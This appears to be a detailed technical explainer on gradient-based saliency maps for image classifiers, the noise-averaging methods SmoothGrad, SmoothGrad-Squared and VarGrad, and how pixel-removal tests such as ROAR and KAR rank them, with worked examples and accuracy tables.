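# Averaged and smoothed saliency maps, and what their scores on removal tests show

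## Gradient saliency maps and the tests that delete pixels

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. The classifier is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a number, the class score, for each class it has learned. Its answer is the class with the highest score. People usually draw the map as a heat map over the image. A doctor might use one to check whether a network that diagnoses disease from scans relies on the diseased tissue or on something irrelevant elsewhere in the scan.

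There are dozens of ways to compute such a map, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. There is also no known correct map to check them against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which pixels mattered to the network would not need to estimate it. Since 2017 researchers have also averaged many maps into one, which gives cleaner pictures. Whether the average is also a better explanation depends on the test used, and most of the tests delete pixels.

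### Three ways to compute a single map

The simplest map is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

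S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S is the class score, and w holds one derivative for each pixel value. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

Each derivative is the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel gets brighter. A large positive value means that making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score a lot. A large negative value means that brightening the pixel would lower the score, and darkening it would raise the score by about as much. A value near zero means that a small change in either direction barely changes the score. In a colour image each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three.

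Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) object in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a derivative shows which changes would make an image more or less like a car, but not which parts of the image are evidence that a car is there. Most people want an explanation to identify those parts.

A near-zero derivative can also mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is standard in these networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

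Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline image x′ (usually a black one) to the real image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, i is the pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. More generally, the attributions of all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get an attribution of zero even if the network relies on them.

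Guided Backprop changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU if the unit's input was negative on the forward pass. Guided Backprop, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, which removes the influence of neurons that would lower the activation under study. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but they no longer show the gradient. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method computes an "imputed version" of it.

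Hooker and colleagues call these three methods base estimators because each produces one map without averaging over noise. Integrated Gradients does average gradients, but it does so along a path, without any randomness.

### Why a single map looks speckled

The gradient map of a photograph of a bird tends to show scattered bright dots instead of a recognizable bird. The usual explanation is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as every ReLU stays on or stays off, the network is exactly linear and its gradient is constant. When the image changes enough to switch one ReLU, the network moves to a different linear piece. The score is continuous across the border, but the gradient jumps. *SmoothGrad* (2017), the paper that introduced averaging over noisy copies of an image, illustrates this by plotting one pixel's three colour derivatives as the whole image moves a short way along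 a straight line. The derivatives fluctuate strongly.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined how much the gradient jumps between nearby inputs. They built toy networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers between the neuron and the output, so with ten layers it is about 0.001.

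I would be wrong to read this as a full account of speckle.

The finding makes the usual explanation of speckle plausible but doesn't prove it for a trained image classifier. The theorem describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Shattering is also much weaker in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. With suitable rescaling, the correlation in these networks falls only as 1/√L. ResNet-50, the network in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, has skip connections. The theorem also compares gradients at different inputs, while speckle is variation between neighbouring pixels of one input.

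*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists two possible explanations for the speckle besides the jumping gradient. One is saturation, as in the flat function above, where important pixels may have small gradients and so fail to stand out. The other is that the speckle is accurate, because the network really does respond to scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. Smoothing the speckle away does no harm if it is an artefact, but hides part of what the network does if it is accurate.

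### From scores to a mask

A removal test first ranks the pixels in a map from the highest score to the lowest. The mask is the set of pixels to delete at a given removal rate, such as the top 10% or the top 50%. Hooker and colleagues delete a pixel by setting it to the average value of its colour channel. Only the order of the scores affects the masks, so doubling every score would leave them unchanged.

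The order depends on what one does with the minus signs. Take an image of four pixels with scores +3, −4, +1 and 0:

| Pixel | Score | Place by signed value | Place by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 4 |

At a removal rate of 25%, the signed ranking deletes A and the ranking by magnitude deletes B. At 75%, the signed ranking has deleted A, C and D. It has kept B, the pixel with the strongest effect, but deleted D, whose score is zero. Squaring the scores gives 9, 16, 1 and 0, which puts the pixels in the same order as ranking by magnitude.

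For a plain gradient, the case for magnitude seems strong, because the sign alone does not determine whether deleting a pixel will lower the score. B's derivative is negative, so if B is brighter than average, deleting it makes it darker and the score goes up. If B is darker than average, deleting it makes it brighter and the score goes down.

The sign is more informative with Integrated Gradients, because the formula already includes the pixel's difference from the baseline. A negative attribution marks a pixel that counted against the class, so someone trying to lower the class score has a reason to remove it last, even though the network used it. Simonyan and colleagues rank pixels by magnitude, while Hooker and colleagues test the raw signed maps and their squares separately, so "the gradient map" refers to different rankings in the two papers.

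### Deleting pixels without retraining

The oldest version of the test leaves the trained network unchanged. It began as pixel flipping, in which the tester takes an image whose pixels have only two values, flips the highest-ranked pixels one at a time and tracks the class score. Samek and colleagues extended this to colour photographs. They divided each image into 9-by-9-pixel squares and replaced the squares with random values, starting with the most relevant. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections.

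Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the score over all steps, counting the untouched image as step zero:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over images

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions, k runs from 0 to L, and f is the class score. If the score goes from 10 to 6 to 4, the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 3.3. If it goes from 10 to 8 to 4, the AOPC is about 2.7. Both deletion orders end at the same score, but the first deletes the more important square sooner.

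Samek and colleagues compared three methods, and gradient maps did worst. On one image collection, they did worse than a random ordering of the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer, did best. Several of the paper's authors had invented that method, though they argue that the test does not favour it.

The main defect of this test is that images with deleted pixels are unlike those the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that the score might drop for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues later measured this effect by deleting 90% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still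 there, but the original network could not use it. Their version of the test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network on the altered images before measuring accuracy.

With or without retraining, a drop in accuracy means little unless it is compared with the drop from a ranking made using no information about the network, such as a random ranking, the obvious control. If deleting the "most important" pixels lowers accuracy no more than deleting random ones, the test gives no evidence that those pixels matter more to the network.

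A second control is the Sobel filter, a fixed formula that marks the places where brightness changes sharply. Objects have outlines, so a method might beat the random ranking just by tracing edges, without using anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it.

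### Faithful maps and maps that look right

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The definition does not refer to what a person would find convincing.

A saliency map can be faithful to the network even if it looks wrong to a viewer, and it can look right without being faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf. A viewer might count that as an error, but if the network uses the leaf to recognise the butterfly, a faithful map has to include it. For the same reason, checking whether a map stays inside a hand-drawn box around the object is a poor test of faithfulness. Conversely, when Adebayo and colleagues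 replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed and still showed a recognisable bird after the network had lost everything it had learned about birds.

A deletion test measures the network's response rather than a viewer's judgment, but it is only one way of turning the definition of faithfulness into a number, and others can contradict it. For example, a network might give a score of 1 if either of two pixels is bright. If both are bright in an image and an explanation names only the first, the explanation looks worthless when that pixel is deleted, because the score stays at 1, but perfect when everything else is deleted instead, because the score is still 1. Shanklin and colleagues prove that deleting and keeping can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the definition of faithfulness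 is too incomplete to settle which ranking is right. They leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the image.

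## 2017 to 2018: averaging maps over noisy copies of an image

In 2017 Daniel Smilkov and four colleagues presented *SmoothGrad* at a workshop on visualization for deep learning. To remove speckle from an image's saliency map, they added random noise to the image, computed the map, repeated this many times with fresh noise, and averaged the maps. By 2018 two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, combined the same maps in different ways. The three methods differ only in the last step of the arithmetic, but that step can change which of two pixels ranks higher, and a removal test depends entirely on the ranking.

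### How SmoothGrad works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the image and add a separate random number to every pixel value, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the saliency map of the noisy copy, for the same class as before.
3. Repeat with new random numbers until there are n maps.
4. Average the n maps pixel by pixel, keeping the signs.

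As a formula:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where εₖ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here x is the image, M(x) is its saliency map, and εₖ is the noise in the k-th copy. The network stays the same throughout.

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's own scores across the n copies, so fine detail can remain if it appears in most of them. Blurring the finished map would also reduce speckle, but it would mix each pixel's score with its neighbours' scores.

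The user has to choose the noise level σ and the number of copies n. *SmoothGrad* expresses σ as a fraction of the difference between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps with noise of about 10 to 20%, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review of such methods. For an image whose values run from 0 to 255, that is a σ of roughly 25 to 51, which looks like heavy film grain. Much less noise leaves the copies nearly identical, so averaging changes little, while much more starts to hide the object itself. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps when they increased n beyond about 50.

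The computation grows in proportion to n, the number of noisy copies. A plain gradient map takes one backward pass through the network, so SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes 50. If each map is itself a sum over many gradients, as in Integrated Gradients, the number of copies is multiplied by the number of gradients per map. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies and 25 points on the path, which makes 375 backward passes for one averaged map. That is practical for a single image, but their retraining test needs a map for every training image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one set of maps takes about 480 million passes.

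### The case for averaging in 2017

The evidence in *SmoothGrad* was mainly visual. With no correct map to compare against, the paper put maps from different methods side by side and checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. This mostly tests whether a map looks right to a person. The paper also checked whether, in a photograph of two objects, the maps for the two classes highlighted different objects. That check has some bearing on faithfulness, because a map that is the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose one of them.

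They also argued that a local average should be more meaningful than the derivative at a single image, because the derivative fluctuates so strongly between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them may be partly accidental.

Suppose S̄(x) is the average class score over all noisy copies of x. As n grows, the averaged gradient map approaches the gradient of S̄. SmoothGrad applied to the gradient therefore explains a smoothed version of the network's score function. Whether it also explains the original network well depends on whether the fluctuations that smoothing removes matter to the network's decisions, and we can't tell that from how clean the maps look.

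In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) used a Taylor expansion to dispute the smoothing argument. They also criticized *SmoothGrad* for not explaining analytically why noise improves the maps.

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so there are no fluctuations to remove. As Adebayo and colleagues note, SmoothGrad then just returns the classifier's weights. It changes a deep network's gradient map only because the network is nonlinear within the range of the noise.

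### Squares and variances

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map, pixel by pixel, before averaging:

(1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ)²

This formula does not appear in the *SmoothGrad* paper. Hooker and colleagues call it an unpublished variant but note that it was the default in the released code. It is still the default in PAIR's *Saliency Library*, the code collection of a Google research group. The library's smoothing function makes 25 copies with 15% noise and squares the maps unless the user turns off an option called "magnitude".

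Other software has the same ambiguity. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, has a class named SmoothGrad with the same three defaults. It takes the square root of the summed squared gradients, which leaves the pixels in the same order as SmoothGrad-Squared. *NoiseTunnel*, in Facebook's Captum library, defaults to the signed mean, with only five copies and a σ of 1.0 in the image's own units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is five to ten times the noise that *SmoothGrad* recommends. Two people who both report "SmoothGrad with default settings" may therefore have ranked their pixels by different quantities.

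VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, credit the idea to Jaime Smith. For each pixel the method measures how far the scores in the noisy copies spread around their average:

(1/n) × Σₖ [M(x + εₖ) − M̂(x)]²

Adebayo and colleagues define VarGrad in one sentence as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad and don't explain why variance should indicate importance, which isn't obvious. In a linear classifier, the weights are exactly what one wants to know, but the gradient never varies, so VarGrad applied to the gradient gives every pixel a score of zero.

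### How the three averages are related

Take one pixel, and let g₁ to gₙ be its scores in the n noisy copies and ḡ their mean. SmoothGrad gives the pixel ḡ. Expanding the square in the variance gives:

(1/n) Σ (gₖ − ḡ)² = (1/n) Σ gₖ² − 2ḡ × (1/n) Σ gₖ + ḡ²

The sum in the middle term, divided by n, is just ḡ, so the last two terms combine to −ḡ². Moving this to the other side gives:

(1/n) Σ gₖ² = ḡ² + (1/n) Σ (gₖ − ḡ)²

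The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Seo and colleagues also write VarGrad in this form. The identity is exact for any set of n numbers if the variance is calculated by dividing by n. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, which multiplies every pixel's variance by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking of pixels by variance.

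Two pixels with four noisy gradients each are enough to make the methods disagree:

| Pixel | Gradients in the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3, −3, +2, −2 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Q | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks Q first because P's gradients cancel out. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank P first because they square before averaging, which prevents the cancellation. Squaring the finished SmoothGrad map would give 0 for P and 1 for Q, so Q would still rank first.

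Which order is better depends on what importance means. For images close to this one, the class score responds strongly to P, but small changes to the image determine whether brightening P raises or lowers the score. The response to Q is weak and always in the same direction. Q is therefore the more informative choice for learning whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, but there is a good case for P if the aim is to learn whether the network is sensitive to the pixel at all.

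P is also the kind of pixel that SmoothGrad was designed to suppress, because the method treats fluctuation in the derivative as noise. VarGrad ranks pixels by that fluctuation, and SmoothGrad-Squared adds it to the square of the average, so it is surprising that these two methods, and not SmoothGrad, did so well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiment.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can also rank pixels differently. A third pixel with a gradient of +3 in all four copies would score 9 under SmoothGrad-Squared, which is higher than P's score, but 0 under VarGrad. If most pixels' gradients vary a lot relative to their mean, though, the two rankings will be close. A pixel whose gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 26 under SmoothGrad-Squared and 25 under VarGrad.

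The noise level affects how close SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are. If σ is so small that all the copies fall on the same linear piece of a ReLU network, the gradient is constant and its variance is zero. SmoothGrad-Squared then ranks pixels by the magnitude of the plain gradient, while VarGrad cannot rank them. With more noise, the copies cross more borders between pieces, and the variance usually makes up a larger share of the mean squared gradient.

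### Averaging other kinds of map

M does not have to be a gradient in any of the three formulas. Adebayo and colleagues define SmoothGrad and VarGrad for any method that turns an image into a map. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, users can combine noise averaging with every attribution method listed there, including those that cover parts of the image and compute no gradient. Combining just three base estimators (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) with three ways of averaging gives nine averaged maps to compare.

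*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two later related methods: NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

Averaging can alter guarantees that some base estimators provide, such as completeness, which no longer holds exactly for Integrated Gradients. After plain averaging, the attributions add up to the average output over the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline, and that average may differ from the output at the original image. After squaring, the attributions don't add up to anything meaningful, and a pixel that counted against the class ranks as high as one that counted equally strongly in its favour.

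Squaring may also fix a defect of Integrated Gradients, which always gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black. Noise shifts a black pixel slightly, making the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) positive in about half of the copies and negative in the rest. The contributions therefore tend to cancel in a signed average, but not in an average of squares. SmoothGrad-Squared can thus rank a black pixel highly when the network relies on it.

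Averaging can't fix a base estimator that barely depends on the network's learned weights, such as Guided Backprop, because the averaged map gets all its information about those weights from the estimator's maps.

### How many copies are enough

Two people who run SmoothGrad on the same image get slightly different maps because they add different random noise. With n independent noisy copies, the typical error in a pixel's average score is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of that pixel's scores across copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies.

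At the usual settings, the errors are still large enough to matter. If P's four gradients are representative, its gradient has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √6.5, or about 2.5. With only four copies, the typical error in P's mean would be about 1.3, which is larger than Q's score of 1, and the gradients would cancel as neatly as they do in the table only by luck. The typical error is about 0.66 with 15 copies and about 0.36 with 50, so a pixel whose true score is zero will still show up as a faint speck.

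Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, analyse this convergence using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. If a pixel's score always lies between l and u, the chance that the average of n scores is off by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nt² / (u − l)²)

To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

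n = (u − l)² × ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For scores between −1 and +1, about 740 copies keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 2,950 keep it below 0.05. These are worst-case figures, and most pixels need fewer copies. The bound gives little practical guidance for gradients, because the only general limit Binder and colleagues give on the range u − l is a product of the sizes of the weights in all the layers, which can be enormous. For some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), they prove a limit that does not depend on the weights.

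They also measured convergence directly. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they averaged gradient maps over two separate sets of noisy copies and measured the distance between the two averages. They did this with sets of 25, 50 and 100 copies. They squared the maps before averaging, so the experiment applies to SmoothGrad-Squared in particular.

On ResNet-50, with 25 copies, the median distance for squared gradients was 447 times that for one version of LRP. With 100 copies, it was 655 times as large. Most of this gap arises because gradients and LRP scores have very different scales. When Binder and colleagues rescaled all the averages to the same overall size, the ratios fell to 2.2 and 3.1.

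The increase in the ratio is harder to explain by scale. If both distances shrank as 1/√n, their ratio would stay the same, as it did, at about 337, when the gradient multiplied by the input was averaged instead of the squared gradient. If the LRP distance halved between 25 and 100 copies, as the theory predicts, the distance for squared gradients fell by only about a quarter. Squaring exaggerates the occasional very large derivative, so a few extreme copies may dominate the average. The 1/√n rule may therefore be optimistic for SmoothGrad-Squared at the sample sizes people use.

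### What more copies cannot fix

Averaging over more copies reduces the random error, and the map approaches the exact average for the chosen noise level σ. A different σ gives a different average, and using more copies doesn't help determine which σ is right.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested maps on computer-generated scenes in which the position of the relevant objects is known. The results for SmoothGrad and VarGrad were highly sensitive to the number of copies and the noise level. Both methods did best with 300 copies and a noise level of 0.05. That is well over the usual number of copies and, if the level is a fraction of the pixel range, half the lowest noise that *SmoothGrad* recommends. Tuning these settings on a test with known answers may produce a good map, but no such test exists for most photographs.

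Adding noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, producing images that could not exist. A white pixel is already at the maximum, so about half of the random numbers push it too high. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error "inherent noise" and measures it by the probability that a noisy value falls outside the range, which it puts as high as 12.62%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range and σ is 15% of it, about 12% of the noisy values fall outside. This share doesn't measure how wrong the map is. Making more copies doesn't change the share, which is largest in the brightest and darkest parts of the picture.

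## 2018 to 2019: the retraining experiment that separated good averages from bad

The 2018 workshop paper *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, introduced ROAR and used it to compare single maps with averaged ones. A longer version appeared at NeurIPS in December 2019. SmoothGrad did worse than deleting pixels at random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both random deletion and any single map.

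### How ROAR works

The test has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use it to compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image. Each map explains the score of the class that the network predicts.
3. In every image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
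5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. There is no correct accuracy, because nobody knows in advance how much information the important pixels contain. Rankings can therefore only be compared meaningfully with each other, at the same removal rate.

Every training image contains the filler colour, so the new network can learn that the filler means nothing. It can also learn to use evidence that the old network did not use. If the deleted pixels have near-copies elsewhere in the image, the new network can use those and remain accurate. Low accuracy therefore suggests that the deletion removed most of the information about the class.

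Before using photographs, Hooker and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data for which they knew which inputs were informative. Each example had 16 input values, and only 4 contained information about the class. They compared the correct ranking with a random one and with the correct ranking reversed, which deletes the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the reversed ranking, so the worst possible explanation would have looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy under the reversed ranking stayed high until they began deleting the informative inputs.

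### The scale of the experiment

The experiment used ResNet-50 throughout, with photographs from ImageNet and two smaller public collections, Birdsnap and Food 101. Birdsnap has 47,386 training images of birds to classify by species, and Food 101 has 75,750 training images of dishes.

Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 methods, including the three base estimators, squared versions of single maps, and averages over 15 noisy copies. For each method, they altered the images at five rates, from 10% to 90%, once by removing the top-ranked pixels and once by keeping only those. In total, they produced 540 altered collections, trained five networks on each (2,700 training runs), and reported the mean accuracy.

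The random ranking gives a rough idea of the error in these means. The experiment included both removing a random 90% of pixels and keeping a random 10%, which are the same treatment. The two results differ by 0.07 percentage points on ImageNet, 0.24 on Food 101 and 0.88 on Birdsnap, so gaps of several points are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Lower is better, except in the first row, which is the accuracy on unaltered images. The last rows show results for three averages of gradient maps.

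| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
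| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

All three single maps did worse than random on all three collections, and worse than the edge filter. SmoothGrad did even worse than the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest came within two points of the accuracy reached on intact photographs.

Hooker and colleagues describe the single maps as worse than random at every removal rate, which is nearly true. The exception is Guided Backprop at the 10% rate, which beat random on all three datasets by less than two percentage points. SmoothGrad made some maps worse, but it improved Guided Backprop on ImageNet, lowering accuracy from 70.38% to 64.93%, though not enough to beat random.

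SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random baseline with every base estimator on every dataset. They performed worst with Integrated Gradients, where ImageNet accuracy was 29.41% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 25.25% for VarGrad. The two methods usually gave similar results, which Hooker and colleagues suggest happens when the mean of the noisy maps is close to zero. The gradient maps on Food 101 are an exception, with accuracies of 8.34% and 15.69%, so the mean probably had some effect there.

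Guided Backprop on Birdsnap gave the lowest accuracy in the whole experiment, at 5.21% after SmoothGrad-Squared and 5.20% after VarGrad. Lower accuracy is a better score on ROAR, so the best scores came from averaging maps that barely depend on the network's learned weights. This is a problem for reading ROAR as a measure of faithfulness.

The removal rate matters as well. These are the ImageNet accuracies at all five rates:

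| Pixels removed | Random | SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65 | 69.35 |
| 30% | 71.02 | 60.28 |
| 50% | 69.13 | 41.55 |
| 70% | 67.06 | 29.45 |
| 90% | 63.53 | 11.09 |

On ImageNet, removing a random tenth of the pixels lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with intact images. Removing the tenth that SmoothGrad-Squared ranks highest lowered it by only about three points more. The difference became large once the mask covered a third or half of the image. People reading a heat map usually look at the few brightest spots, and the ImageNet results are only modest evidence that SmoothGrad-Squared puts the right pixels there. The evidence is better on Birdsnap, where removing the top tenth lowered accuracy to 42.88%, compared with 60.11% for a random tenth.

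### Squaring alone and averaging alone

SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared differ only in the squaring, so Hooker and colleagues tested whether squaring alone could explain the difference in their results. They squared single maps without averaging. Squaring helped every base estimator. The largest gain they single out is for Guided Backprop, where squaring lowered accuracy at 90% removal by 8.43 points. But the squared single maps were still only slightly better than random, and far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared.

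SmoothGrad, which only averages, also did worse than the random baseline, so neither averaging nor squaring alone explains the gain. The results table omits a SmoothGrad map squared after averaging. That comparison would have helped to show whether the gain comes from pixels whose gradients are large but keep changing sign.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that, in the altered photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to remove whole objects, while the other rankings leave enough for the object to remain recognisable. They did not explain why squaring before averaging should have this effect, and they called for more research. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the missing explanation the paper's main weakness, because readers learned that two methods stood out but not why. Two reviewers also asked for a test of coarser maps, in case the score depends more on a map's style than on its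 accuracy.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

KAR, keep and retrain, reverses the test. The new network trains on images that contain only the top-ranked pixels, and high accuracy is now the better result. Keeping the top 10% and removing the top 90% both leave a tenth of the image, so one can compare them directly. They differ only in which end of the ranking survives. The table again uses averages of gradient maps:

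| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 10% left | Birdsnap, bottom 10% left | Food 101, top 10% left | Food 101, bottom 10% left | ImageNet, top 10% left | ImageNet, bottom 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 | 70.47 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 | 63.25 | 11.09 |
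| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 | 74.24 | 15.69 | 53.38 | 10.41 |

A good ranking should score high when its top pixels remain and low when its bottom pixels remain. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have by far the biggest differences between the two scores, but almost entirely because they score low when the bottom 10% remains. When the top 10% remains, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both beat them on every dataset, and on ImageNet SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do no better than random.

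Hooker and colleagues based their conclusions on ROAR because they thought KAR accuracies fell in too narrow a range to distinguish methods well. The range is narrow on ImageNet, where every ranking except VarGrad of the gradient falls between 62% and 71% with the top 10% left. On Birdsnap, however, the range is wide enough to be informative, from 37% for a random ranking to 65% for SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients.

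VarGrad's 53.38% on ImageNet may be unreliable. It is ten points below SmoothGrad-Squared, but the two methods are within about a point of each other in the same test on Birdsnap and Food 101, and almost equal on ImageNet when 30% of the pixels remain. One failed training run among the five could produce a gap that large. Without this number, the methods that did best on the removal test look average rather than bad on the keeping test.

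They can do well on one test and not the other because the tests reward different rankings. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly the same, so most of the evidence for a class is repeated many times. To do well at removal, a ranking has to put all the copies near the top, since any that remain will help the new network. Only one copy of each piece of evidence is needed to do well at keeping, and further copies take up space that could be used for another part of the object.

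ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a tenth of an image is about 5,000 pixels. If they are spread evenly, they amount to a thumbnail of the whole scene, about 71 pixels on each side, in which people and networks can recognise most objects. If the same pixels form one square block, they show one region in full detail and nothing else, perhaps a dog's ear and part of its head. Rankings that remove whole objects are likely to pick out something closer to the block.

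As expected, this handicap shrinks as the block grows. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top 30% of ImageNet pixels, SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient reached 69.79% accuracy, about three points above a random ranking. With the top 90% kept, it reached 73.96%, the highest accuracy for any ranking at that rate, so the pixels it ranks last are the ones a network can most easily do without.

### What happened to the minus signs

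In the last table, accuracy for the gradient and SmoothGrad is almost the same whether the top tenth or the bottom tenth remains. For SmoothGrad on Food 101, the accuracies are 83.30% and 83.14%, both close to the 84.54% for intact images.

This is probably because these rankings use signed values, which put the pixels with the largest negative derivatives last. Removing the "top 90%" therefore leaves a tenth of the image to which the network responds strongly, so even an excellent map would score badly.

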